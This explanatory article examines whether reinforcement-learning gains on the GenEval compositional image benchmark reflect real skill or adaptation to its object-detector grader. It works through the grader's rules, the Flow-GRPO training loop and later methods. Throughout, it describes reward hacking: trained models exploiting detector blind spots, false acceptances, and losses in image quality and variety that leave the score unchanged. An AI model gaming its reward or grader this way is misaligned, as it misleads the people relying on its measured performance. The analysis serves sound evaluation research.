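# When rapid gains on a compositional benchmark come from learning its grader rather than the skill

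## The question: what a jump in a benchmark score can mean

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into an image. Most current models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until an image remains. The starting noise changes from run to run, so the same prompt produces different images, some of which may not fit the request. Any measure of how well a model follows prompts is therefore a rate over many images.

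Compositional prompts are requests that combine objects with counts, colours or positions, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear" or "a photo of four giraffes". They are useful for measurement because an image either fits the prompt or doesn't. Each part that someone could check separately (an object, an attribute, a count, a relation) is an atom, and an image is correct only if every atom is. Models used to be bad at following such prompts. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested the open models available at the time, and the best results were 15% of images correct for relative position and 35% for two objects in two different colours.

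People can mark such images easily, but they are slow and cost money. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) needed 23,226 human annotations to re-mark the images of just eight models. Benchmarks therefore use an automatic program, the grader, to mark images. GenEval's grader uses an object detector, a vision model that outlines and names the objects in an image and attaches a confidence to each. Fixed rules then use the outlines to mark the image right or wrong. When GenEval was released, its grader agreed with people on 83% of images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%.

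A grader that needs no human can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of images for one prompt, and the grader marks each of them. The marks serve as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. An update makes the images with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats over thousands of prompts. The model gets no examples of correct pictures during this training, only marks on its own attempts.

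*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran this loop on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a publicly available image model, with GenEval's own grader supplying the reward. The model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%.

A jump in the score is not enough to establish that the model learned to count, colour and place objects, though that is the obvious explanation and may well be at least partly right.

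### Three quantities behind one score

Let p be the share of a model's images that really do match their prompts, as a careful person would judge. Let a be the chance that the grader passes an image that matches, and b the chance that it passes one that does not. Then

score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A false rejection is a matching image that the grader fails, so a rises as false rejections fall. A false acceptance is a non-matching image that the grader passes, and b is the rate of those. Raising a or b raises the score. Raising p does too, as long as the grader passes matching images more often than non-matching ones, but only p measures the skill. The reward depends on the same three quantities, and nothing in the training loop separates their effects.

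The first quantity, p, can rise in two ways, depending on what the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already do. In sharpening, the trained model more often produces images that the base model already produced sometimes. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, drew 32 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from the trained model that Liu and colleagues released. For "a cow and a horse", the base model succeeded 9 times and the trained model 30 times. Unlocking is a gain on prompts that the base model did not solve within a stated number of samples. For "a carrot left of an orange", the base model failed in all 128 attempts, and the trained model succeeded in 32 out of 32. The stated number matters because 128 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 2%. For someone who wants a correct picture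 on the first try, both kinds of gain are real, provided that the verdicts are right. In these two examples, the detector used for the reward also gave the verdicts.

Now suppose that p stays the same and a rises. The images are no more correct than before, but the detector recognises them more readily. In an example from Zhang and Liu, the base model is asked for "a purple bear" and draws a purple toy bear. The detector labels it "teddy bear", a separate class, so the image fails. One version of the trained model draws a purple animal instead and passes every time. The score on that prompt rose from zero to perfect, although many people would have accepted the toy.

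False rejections like this are common enough to matter. Kamath and colleagues show a dining table, drawn by the 2025 model Bagel, that GenEval's detector labels as a bench. They also point out that a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the outlines of the two objects overlap too much. Human raters gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a larger version of the model in the central case, a score of 77.0%, while the grader gave it 69.6%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the scores were 93.1% and 75.4%. Grader errors may account for a larger share of the remaining failures in better models. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering image models during generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval's grader had failed and accepted 190 of them. This also suggests that many of the grader's rejections are wrong, though the recheck was automatic and not done by people.

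A model that the grader scores seven points too low could gain roughly that much by drawing in a way that the detector accepts more often. The possible gain is somewhat larger, because false acceptances cancel some of the false rejections in the seven-point figure. If the Medium model resembles the Large one in this respect, which Kamath and colleagues did not test, a gain anywhere near 32 points would be hard to reach this way.

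The third quantity, b, has no such ceiling. In principle, a model could reach a perfect score with every image wrong. For example, an image might show a bench beside a brown, vaguely bear-shaped lump that no person would call a bear, but that the detector identifies as one with enough confidence to pass the image. If training made such lumps more frequent, the score would rise while the skill stayed the same or declined. GenEval's published rules also allow a milder kind of false acceptance. For most prompts, they require at least the requested number of each object, so an image for "a carrot and a couch" can pass with two couches in it.

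In the central case, there is little sign that b went up. Zhang and Liu found that images that pass only because of this tolerance for extra objects made up 13% of the base model's output and under 3% of the trained model's. The training reward was stricter about extra objects than the published rule. Human labels also suggest that b did not rise. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, had people mark one image from each model for each of 398 new GenEval-style prompts, and ran a detector-based grader like GenEval's on the same images.

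| | Base model, best of 16 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people (p) | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct images that the grader passes (a) | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Wrong images that the grader passes (b) | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Score from the grader | 59.5% | 70.4% |

The trained model leads by 10.8 points on the grader's scores (the scores in the table are rounded) but by 5.5 in human judgments. In the formula, raising p to the trained model's level while holding a and b fixed adds 3.6 points to the score. The higher pass rate for correct images adds 8.2, and the lower rate of false acceptances subtracts 1.0. Changing the order of these steps shifts each figure by less than a point. So most of this lead came from correct images being easier for a detector to accept, and none of it came from wrong images being accepted.

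These proportions do not apply to the rise from 63% to 95%. In Bhatnagar's comparison, another model had picked each base image as the best of 16, which raised p for the base model. Against ordinary base images, skill would account for a considerably larger share of the gain.

Sometimes the routes are so mixed in one prompt that it is unclear which of them raised the score. For "a book above a laptop", Zhang and Liu report that the base model tends to draw a book lying on a laptop and often hiding it. The grader accepted one such attempt in 128. The trained model draws the two objects apart, one over the other on a plain background, and passes 31 times out of 32. By the grader's count, the base model almost never solved this prompt. But a book lying on a laptop is above it in one ordinary sense of the word, and someone who accepts the base model's pictures would attribute the gain mainly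 to fewer false rejections.

### Losses that leave the score alone

Since the score counts only atoms, a model can get worse in other respects, such as image quality, without losing a point. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as warped or merged objects. They scored the images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that other researchers use as a reward. In 143 pairs, both images got the same score. In one of these, both images show a bird above some scissors, and both got full marks.

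Training can raise a benchmark score while making the images worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues trained their model with and without a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. Both versions reached 95% on GenEval. On DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, the base model scored 4.07, the version with the penalty 4.01, and the version without it 2.77.

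Training can also reduce the variety of a model's images. When the base model is prompted several times for a dog to the right of a tie, the pictures differ, though most of them show a dog wearing the tie. The trained model puts the dog and tie side by side on a plain background, in nearly the same composition every time. Over 200 prompts, Zhang and Liu found that the average difference between images of the same prompt fell by a third, even with the KL penalty in place. Some of that fall is harmless, because failures take many forms and removing them makes the remaining images more alike. But when they compared only correct images with each other, the fall was almost as large.

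The line between lost quality and false acceptance is not sharp. A bear with five legs may be a bad picture of a bear or not a picture of a bear. To separate the two, Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators one question about the match with the prompt and another about quality. As a rule of thumb, Bhatnagar's labellers counted an object if an ordinary viewer who had not read the prompt would recognize it as that object. Anyone who draws the line elsewhere will get a somewhat different b from the same images.

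### When the benchmark is also the reward

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy called *Problems of Monetary Management*, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

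GenEval's 83% agreement with people is a regularity of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues established it on images from two models of the time and on pictures retrieved from a web collection, none of which came from training against the detector. Reinforcement learning favours whatever passes, so it can move a model towards kinds of images on which nobody has checked the agreement, and where it may not hold. Agreement can also weaken without such training, as the low marks for recent models show, but that drift makes scores too low, whereas training against the grader could make them too high.

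The bad outcome is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what its designers wanted it to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made it one of five research problems and gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera. Hong and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for cases where performance on the true objective gets worse. Their definition would cover the warped bird but probably not the purple bear, where the score rose and little was lost.

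The usual protection against inflated scores is to test on prompts held out of training. Liu and colleagues carefully removed GenEval's test prompts from the training set, including versions that only swap the order of the objects. Zhang and Liu found none of the 553 official prompts among the 33,199 distinct training prompts. So the model can't merely have memorised answers to the test.

A gain on held-out prompts does not rule out a model that has adapted to the grader, because the detector that shaped the model in training also scores the new prompts, and it brings the same errors to them. If well-separated objects on a plain background are easier to detect, that style will help with a zebra and a bed that never appeared together in training just as it helps with the pairs that did. Held-out prompts show that a gain carries over to new requests, but they don't help determine a and b.

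The same benchmark can still serve as an outside check on models trained for something else. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) trained models on two rewards that predict which images people prefer, then tested them on GenEval with a fixed set of 200 prompts. The base model scored 63.3% and the trained ones 69.0% and 67.4%. GenEval's detector played no part in the training, so nothing directly pushed the models to exploit its blind spots. Their smaller rise doesn't show that the 95% overstates skill, since they weren't being trained on composition. But their gains are easier to take at face value than gains made when the detector supplies the reward.

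## How an object detector grades an image

The rules GenEval's grader applies to the detector's output are simple enough to work through by hand. This is useful because a model in training is rewarded for any image the rules accept, including those they accept by mistake.

### The prompts

Ghosh and colleagues wrote one template for each of six tasks and filled in the blanks at random. They drew 100 prompts per task and removed duplicates, which left 553.

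| Task | Prompts | Example ("a photo of ...") | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a bench | the object |
| Two objects | 99 | a book and a laptop | both objects |
| Counting | 80 | four giraffes | the object and its number |
| Colours | 94 | a red bicycle | the object and its colour |
| Position | 100 | a dog right of a tie | both objects and their arrangement |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a black kite and a green bear | both objects, each in its own colour |

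The object names are the 80 classes of COCO, a Microsoft collection of labelled photographs used to train most leading detectors. A detector like this can only identify classes it has learned, so the benchmark's prompts are limited to those objects. Counts run from two to four, and the relative positions are "left of", "right of", "above" and "below". There are ten colours. Ghosh and colleagues left out gray because gray objects often look nearly black or white.

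Filling templates at random produces odd prompts that few photographs match, such as "a hair drier below an elephant" or "a purple suitcase and an orange pizza". When Ghosh and colleagues searched a very large web collection for the best matches to each prompt, only 3% of the images they retrieved passed on position, and none passed on attribute binding. A model therefore can't do well on these tasks by reproducing common scenes.

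### From boxes to a verdict

The detector is a Mask2Former model trained on COCO photographs. For each object it finds, it returns a class name, a confidence between 0 and 1, a rectangular box, and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The grader discards detections with a confidence below 0.3. For the single-object and two-object tasks, it only checks that the requested classes are among the remaining detections.

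Position takes some arithmetic. Let A and B be the two objects, x_A and x_B the horizontal centres of their boxes, and w_A and w_B the widths of the boxes. Then

B is right of A if x_B > x_A + 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

B is left of A if x_B < x_A − 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

"Above" and "below" work the same way, with vertical centres and heights. The added term is a minimum distance. Without it, a difference of one pixel would be enough to count one object as left of the other, even when the two are merged or overlapping and people would often see neither as being to the left.

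In an invented example, the prompt is "a photo of a bench left of a bear" and the image is 512 pixels wide. The detector returns a bench with confidence 0.94, whose box runs from pixel 30 to pixel 230, and a bear with confidence 0.88, at about the same height in the image, from 270 to 470. It also returns a potted plant with confidence 0.21, which the grader discards. Both remaining boxes are 200 pixels wide, so the minimum distance between their centres is 0.1 × (200 + 200) = 40 pixels. The bench's centre is at 130 and the bear's is at 370, so the bench is 240 pixels to the left and the image passes.

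In an image where the bear sits on the bench, the bench's box might run from 100 to 400 and the bear's from 190 to 350. Their centres are then at 250 and 270, which is 20 pixels apart. The minimum distance is 46 pixels, so the bench is not left of the bear by this rule, and the image correctly fails.

Counting needs a higher confidence threshold. Suppose an image generated for "a photo of four giraffes" does show four, and the detector reports giraffes with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.62 and 0.35. The last two are stray boxes around parts of animals it has already found. With the usual threshold of 0.3, the grader would count six giraffes and fail a correct image. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that the detector tends to produce such surplus boxes when an image contains several objects of one type, so they raised the threshold to 0.9 for counting. At that threshold, the grader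 counts four and passes the image. The change raised the grader's agreement with people on counting from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The higher threshold can also cause errors. If one of the four giraffes stands half behind a tree and gets a confidence of 0.87, the count is three and a correct image fails. If a fifth giraffe in the distance gets a confidence of 0.85, the count stays at four and a wrong image passes.

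To identify an object's colour, the grader crops the image to the object's box and uses the mask to paint the background gray. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text, then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for each of the ten colours, and the grader picks the best match. Cropping and masking make a large difference when an image has two coloured objects. On attribute binding, the grader's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.01 when CLIP saw the whole image and 0.49 with both steps. Agreement between two people was 0.65.

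Each image is marked either right or wrong. If the prompt is "a purple suitcase and an orange pizza", an image of a purple suitcase next to a red pizza scores zero, as a blank image would, though the reward used in training does give partial credit. The code that Ghosh and colleagues released also records whether each failure was due to a missing object or to the wrong count, colour or position.

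The benchmark uses four images per prompt, or 2,212 in all. The grader averages the verdicts within each task, then averages the six task scores with equal weight. Repeating the procedure with different random noise changes the overall score by one or two points, so chance can't explain a rise from 63% to 95%.

### Two rules for extra objects

GenEval's official rule tolerates extra objects on most prompts. Counting prompts are the exception, so five giraffes fail when the prompt asks for four.

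The public code for training on GenEval scores the same detections but gives full marks only if they include exactly the requested number of each object. Zhang and Liu call this the strict rule. In the example of the bench and the bear, suppose the detector also reports a second bear, with confidence 0.41. The image still passes the official rule, which checks positions using the most confident detection of each object, but it fails the strict rule because the detector reported two bears.

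Zhang and Liu applied both rules to the same images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from the model that Liu and colleagues trained. The table shows the percentage of images that pass.

| Task | Base model, official | Base model, strict | Trained model, official | Trained model, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| Two objects | 78 | 50 | 99 | 95 |
| Counting | 55 | 55 | 94 | 94 |
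| Colours | 80 | 71 | 91 | 89 |
| Position | 23 | 16 | 96 | 94 |
| Attribute binding | 54 | 37 | 85 | 79 |
| All prompts | 64 | 51 | 94 | 91 |

On the same images, the gain is 30 points under the official rule and 40 under the strict one. Most of the difference comes from the base model, which often draws more objects than the prompt names. Anyone comparing two papers on GenEval therefore needs to know which rule each used. Under the official rule, the largest gain by far is in position, which rises from 23% to 96%. Each task counts for a sixth of the overall score, so this rise adds about 12 points.

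It isn't obvious which rule is closer to what people mean. The official rule passes images with unwanted extra objects. The strict rule requires exact counts, but outside the counting task it still counts every detection with a confidence above 0.3. Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold for counting because of stray boxes, and on the other tasks those boxes can make a correct image fail the strict rule. On single-object prompts, 14% of the base model's images pass the official rule and fail the strict one. Some of these images surely show two benches where the prompt asked for one, but others may show one bench for which the detector returned an extra box.

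### How well the grader agreed with people in 2023

To check the grader, Ghosh and colleagues collected 1,200 images for 100 of the prompts, 400 each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL (the best model in their comparison) and the web collection. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotated each image, for a total of 6,000 annotations. The workers listed the objects they could recognise, answered questions about number, colour, realism and relative position, then rated how well the image fitted the prompt.

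All five annotators agreed on 860 of the images. The grader matched their judgment on 91% of these, compared with 83% of all images. So much of the grader's disagreement with the annotators was over images on which they also disagreed with each other, but it was still wrong on about one in eleven of the images they agreed on.

The alternative at the time was CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to give the whole image a single score for how well it fits the prompt. With the best cut-off for each task, CLIPScore agreed with people on 80% of images, close to the detector's 83%. The gap was much wider on position, where CLIPScore reached 68% and the detector 82%. On that task, the detector agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other (80%).

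However, the position result depends partly on the instructions. Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to judge positions in the flat picture, from the viewer's perspective, as the grader does. If the annotators had been free to use "below" as they would in a real room, agreement might have been lower.

An agreement rate doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections, but the scores suggest that most of the grader's errors were false rejections. People scored IF-XL's images at 72%, while the grader scored the model at 61%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 the figures were 57% and 50%, and for the web images 42% and 35%. The human scores come from the annotated images and the grader's scores from all 553 prompts, so the gaps are only approximate. If they hold for the annotated images as well, about three quarters of the grader's errors were false rejections, and it would have passed roughly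 78% of matching images and 10% of non-matching ones. These rates are a and b in the score formula, and they are fairly close to the 78.9% and 13.6% that Bhatnagar measured for a newer base model.

Ghosh and colleagues chose the thresholds, 0.9 for counting and 0.1 in the position rule, to maximise agreement with these same annotations, so the lack of images from models trained against the detector matters for the thresholds as well as the agreement rate. To guard against overfitting, they split the annotations into five parts and found that the values chosen on four parts also worked on the remaining one, with about 82% agreement in both tasks. But all five parts contained the same kinds of images. A threshold of 0.9 separates real giraffes from stray boxes fairly well in these images, but it may not in images from a model trained against the detector.

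### Where the grader errs

The colour check can fail on objects with holes. The mask of a bicycle may include the gaps in its frame, so the image given to CLIP also shows whatever is behind them. CLIP could then label a red bicycle in front of a green hedge as green, which would be a false rejection. A false acceptance is also possible. Ghosh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 sometimes put the requested colour in the background instead of on the object, so a black bicycle in front of a red wall might pass as a red bicycle. False rejections should be more common, since a false acceptance needs the background to match the one colour in the prompt.

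CLIP also has to choose one of the ten colours, and gray isn't among them. It will give a gray handbag another label, most likely black or white, so the image could pass for "a black handbag", which would be a mild false acceptance.

When several objects of the same type overlap, the detector may merge their boxes. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, the detector can count four that stand close together as three and reject a correct image, or count five as four and accept an incorrect one. Which error is more common depends on whether the image generator tends to draw the right number or too many.

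The detector is also weak on drawings and clip art because it learned mostly from photographs. If it misses a cartoon bear or mistakes it for something else, the image fails even though many people would accept it. Every GenEval prompt asks for "a photo", so a strict reader could reject the cartoon anyway. But the grader has no rule about style, so a cartoon that the detector recognises passes, which the strict reader would count as a false acceptance.

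The detector can misgrade position prompts when one object is under another. In Kamath and colleagues' example of a suitcase under a table, the result under the published formula depends on the suitcase's size. Suppose the table, including its legs, spans 300 pixels vertically, from 200 to 500 pixels below the top of the image, so its centre is at 350. A large suitcase between the legs runs from 300 to 490, with its centre at 395. That is 45 pixels below the table's centre, but the formula requires at least 0.1 × (300 + 190) = 49 pixels, so the image fails. A small suitcase running from 420 to 490 has its centre 105 pixels below the table's and needs only 37, so it passes. Both suitcases are under the table, so the failure of the large one is a false rejection.

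The detector has to find both objects before the position rule applies, and it may miss one that is partly hidden. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, report that GenEval's rules often give the wrong mark in such cases, while recent models that answer questions about images get them right. They were proposing their own grader for complex spatial prompts, so they had a reason to look for failures, but the problem also appears in Zhang and Liu's images for "a book above a laptop". The base model tends to lay the book on the laptop, and the detector found both objects in only 12 of 32 images. If a person can still recognise the laptop, failing the image for a missing laptop is a false rejection.

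The grader is sometimes right to fail images with overlapping objects. For the prompt "a dog right of a tie", the detector found both objects in 30 of the base model's 32 images but found the requested arrangement in none of them. Few people would say that a dog wearing a tie is to the right of the tie.

A model can avoid many of the false rejections by drawing whole objects, spaced well apart, in a photographic style on a plain background. The detector is then less likely to miss an object, merge two or misjudge a colour.

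## How reinforcement learning trains a model against the detector

Whether training pushes a model towards images that suit the detector depends on how the training uses the detector's scores to update the model. Flow-GRPO, which produced the rise from 63% to 95%, is the most useful method to examine in detail because most later methods change one part of it and keep the rest.

### Random steps from noise to image

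Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow model. In its original training, the network saw real pictures mixed with noise. If x_0 is a picture, x_1 is pure noise and t is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t) × x_0 + t × x_1

The network takes x_t, t and the prompt as input and predicts v, the direction from the picture to the noise (x_1 − x_0). To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted direction in steps of size Δt until t reaches 0:

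x_(t−Δt) = x_t − v × Δt

Nothing in this process is random except the starting noise. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why that doesn't suit reinforcement learning. The update needs the probability of each step the model took, which is expensive to compute for a deterministic path. The model also learns from differences between its own attempts, and the starting noise alone provides too little variety. They therefore made every step partly random:

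x_(t−Δt) = x_t − [v + (σ² / 2t) × n] × Δt + σ × √Δt × z

Here n = x_t + (1 − t) × v is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, z is fresh random noise, and σ = η × √(t / (1 − t)) sets how much fresh noise is added. The term with n removes a little extra old noise, and the last term replaces it with new noise. With very small steps, the images follow the same distribution as before. Liu and colleagues set the noise level η to 0.7. When they varied it on another task, writing words in images, a level of 0.1 made learning slow, and far too much noise ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero.

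Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution. The network sets its centre and σ × √Δt sets its spread, so the probability of any step is easy to calculate.

The training images are rougher than the ones the benchmark later scores. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per image in training and 40 in testing, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Images made in 10 random steps show colour drift and blurred detail, but the method only has to identify which images in a group are better than the others.

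*Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) showed that part of the roughness comes from the formula itself. With steps this large, the formula adds more noise than it removes. For example, a step of 0.1 from t = 0.5 should leave noise of strength 0.40, but it leaves about 0.415. Wang and Yu corrected this and got clean training images. Training with GenEval's reward then progressed faster, but it reached the same final score, 97%, as their own run of Flow-GRPO.

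### From marks to an update

The model makes a group of 24 images for each prompt, and the grader gives each one a reward. Let R_i be the reward of image i. Its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An image with a positive advantage scored above its group's average. The second half of the method's name, Group Relative Policy Optimization, refers to this comparison. Researchers first developed that technique for language models. Older methods often train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) points out that the group average makes this network unnecessary.

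The update raises or lowers the probability of individual steps, and all the steps of one image share its advantage. For each step, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the image. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all images and steps, of

min[ρ × A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i] − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Zhang and Liu list ε as 0.0001 in the released settings. For an image with an advantage of 1.22, once a step is 1.0001 times as probable as before, making it more probable no longer increases the first term. This limit keeps the model from changing drastically because of one lucky group. The model then generates new images with the updated weights, so small changes add up over thousands of updates.

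The second term is the KL penalty. D measures how far the current model's step is from the step the base model would have taken:

D = (distance between the two centres)² / (2 × σ² × Δt)

The penalty for moving away from the base model has a weight, β, of 0.04 for GenEval. A higher β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The penalty applies whether the model is learning the skill or a trick that satisfies the detector. For example, it applies both to moving the bench to the correct side of the bear and to replacing the forest behind them with a plain wall.

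Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. In the released settings, each round covers 48 prompts and 1,152 images, and ends with two updates to the adapter.

### Partial credit

The benchmark marks an image right or wrong, but the reward is graded. For a counting prompt it is

R = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_ref is the number of objects in the prompt and N_gen is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, then four earn 1, three or five earn 0.75, and two or six earn 0.5. Nine giraffes earn −0.25. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a group with no correct image would teach the model nothing. Here the model can still learn that three giraffes are closer to four than one is.

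For other prompts, the released code averages the credits for separate atoms. Each object gets a count credit by the same formula, and a colour credit depends on the share of requested objects with the right colour. The position credit is all or nothing. An image with both objects but in the wrong arrangement gets a reward of 3/4. It satisfies two atoms out of three, which would average to 2/3, but the code records an extra 1 when the position is wrong.

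Zhang and Liu sorted images for the 100 official position prompts by their reward:

| Reward | What the detector finds | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | each object once, in the requested arrangement | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.75 | each object once, in another arrangement | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| 1/3 | one object missing or doubled | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| 0 or less | two or more counting errors | 21.7% | 0.5% |

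For example, a model might generate four images for the prompt "a photo of a bench left of a bear", a small group chosen to keep the arithmetic short. One image shows the bench on the left and earns a reward of 1. Two show it on the right and earn 0.75 each, and one has no bench and earns 1/3. The mean is 0.708 and the standard deviation 0.239, so the advantages are about 1.22, 0.17, 0.17 and −1.57. The update strongly favours the correct image and discourages the one without a bench. It also slightly favours the two wrongly arranged images because their rewards are above the group's average, even though the benchmark would fail them.

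In a second group for the same prompt, no image has the bench on the left. Two have it on the right, one has no bench, and one has neither object. The rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are about 0.93, 0.93, −0.40 and −1.46. From this group the model learns to draw one bench and one bear, but not where to put them. If anything, it learns to put the bench on the wrong side. If all four images had earned 0.75, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

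Groups like the second one are common for hard prompts. The base model passed once in 128 attempts at "a book above a laptop", and at that rate about 83% of groups of 24 would contain no success. When a success does occur, it can receive a large advantage. If the other 23 images earn 0.75, the formula gives the correct one an advantage of 4.8 and each of the others −0.2. The released code may weaken this effect. Zhang and Liu's list of settings indicates that the code subtracts each prompt's own mean but scales by a global figure, apparently the standard deviation over all prompts in the round. That changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

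The graded reward can therefore rise a long way before the model learns anything about position. The table shows that the base model's average reward on position prompts is at most 0.47. When the model draws each object exactly once, it arranges them correctly 39% of the time. If training fixed only the counting errors and left that 39% unchanged, the average reward would rise to about 0.85, although 61% of the images would still be wrong. An early rise in reward during training is weak evidence that the model is learning "left of".

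The trained model got past that point, at least by the detector's count, since it arranges the objects correctly in 98% of the images where each appears once. Zhang and Liu suggest that it learned from the prompts on which some attempts succeed. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that helps it put a cup to the left of a fork may also help it place a bench and a bear. They did not measure this effect inside the network, but it would explain how the model could improve on prompts where it almost never succeeded early on.

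### The training prompts and the results

Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts, removed the test prompts, and gave more weight to tasks on which the base model was weak. The ratio of position, counting, attribute binding, colours, two objects and single objects was 7:5:3:1:1:0. The table shows each task's share of the training prompts and the GenEval scores they report.

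| Task | Share of training prompts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 24% | 99% |
| Counting | 29% | 50% | 95% |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 52% | 86% |
| Colours | 6% | 81% | 92% |
| Two objects | 6% | 78% | 99% |
| Single object | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Overall | | 63% | 95% |

The three tasks the model practiced most account for about four fifths of the overall rise. They also had the most room to improve, so these figures can't separate the effect of practice from that of a low starting point. The two-object task gained 21 points with only 6% of the prompts, but every position and attribute-binding prompt also requires the model to draw two objects.

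The held-out counting prompts closely resemble the training prompts. With 80 object classes and counts of two, three and four, the template allows only 240 prompts. The test uses 80 of them, and Zhang and Liu found the other 160 in the training file, each repeated about 92 times on average. A model tested on four giraffes may well have practised drawing two and three giraffes, and four of many other things. Position prompts are far more varied, with 20,588 different ones in the file.

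Liu and colleagues also compared their model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 84% overall, 75% on position and 61% on attribute binding. These scores don't show that the much smaller trained model follows prompts better than GPT-4o, because the detector had scored the smaller model's images throughout its training, and GPT-4o may have lost many points to false rejections, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did.

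The update rule also matters. Liu and colleagues tried simpler rules with the same reward, such as ordinary training on the best image in each group. That raised the score, but less than Flow-GRPO did.

### Faster methods, same detector

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 training steps to reach 95%. If each step is a single update, with two updates per round, the detector scored nearly three million images in that time. Other groups soon found ways to reach 95% faster.

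One approach is to assign credit more precisely. Flow-GRPO gives all the steps of an image the same advantage, although the early steps settle the layout and the late ones add detail. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) made one step random at a time and measured the resulting variation in the final reward, which predicts human preferences. The variation was largest for the first three steps and close to zero for the last few. The method follows the deterministic path to a chosen step, branches into six random versions there, and finishes each without further randomness, so differences in reward between the branches come from that step. Four starting noises with six branches each make up the usual group of 24. The method also gives early steps more weight in the update.

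In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward each sampling step for the change in reward it brings. To measure that change, they finish the image twice without randomness, from just before the step and from just after it, and take the difference between the two rewards. If a step reverses the trend of the reward, they also credit it with the later change.

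DiffusionNFT, a method from Zheng and colleagues, needs only the finished images and their rewards, not the probabilities of the steps. It adds noise to each image, as in the original training of a flow model, and adjusts the network's predictions towards the better images and away from the worse ones. Training on the better images alone made the model collapse. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) also returns to the original training objective and weights each image by its advantage. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps a clipped update like Flow-GRPO's but estimates the probability of the finished image instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

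| Method | GenEval score | Source of the score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 95% | Liu and colleagues | over 5,000 steps |
| Flow-GRPO, repeated | 97% | Tong and colleagues; Wang and Yu | |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 97% | Tong and colleagues | |
| Advantage Weighted Matching | 89% | *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* | up to 34 times faster than Flow-GRPO |
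| DiffusionNFT | 98% | Zheng and colleagues | within 1,000 steps |
| Finished-image probabilities | 96% | *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* | 360 rounds |
| Step-by-step rewards | 97% | Tong and colleagues | |

The speeds are only roughly comparable. The factor of 34 is the largest speedup across three tasks and two base models, so the speedup on GenEval may be smaller. The 89% score for the same method is also doubtful, because the six task scores listed beside it average 85%.

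The order of the methods at the top of the table means little. Tong and colleagues ran three of them in the same setup and got 96.7% for Flow-GRPO, 97.0% for the branching method and 97.3% for the better version of their own method. These differences are within random noise. Wang and Yu describe the benchmark as close to saturated.

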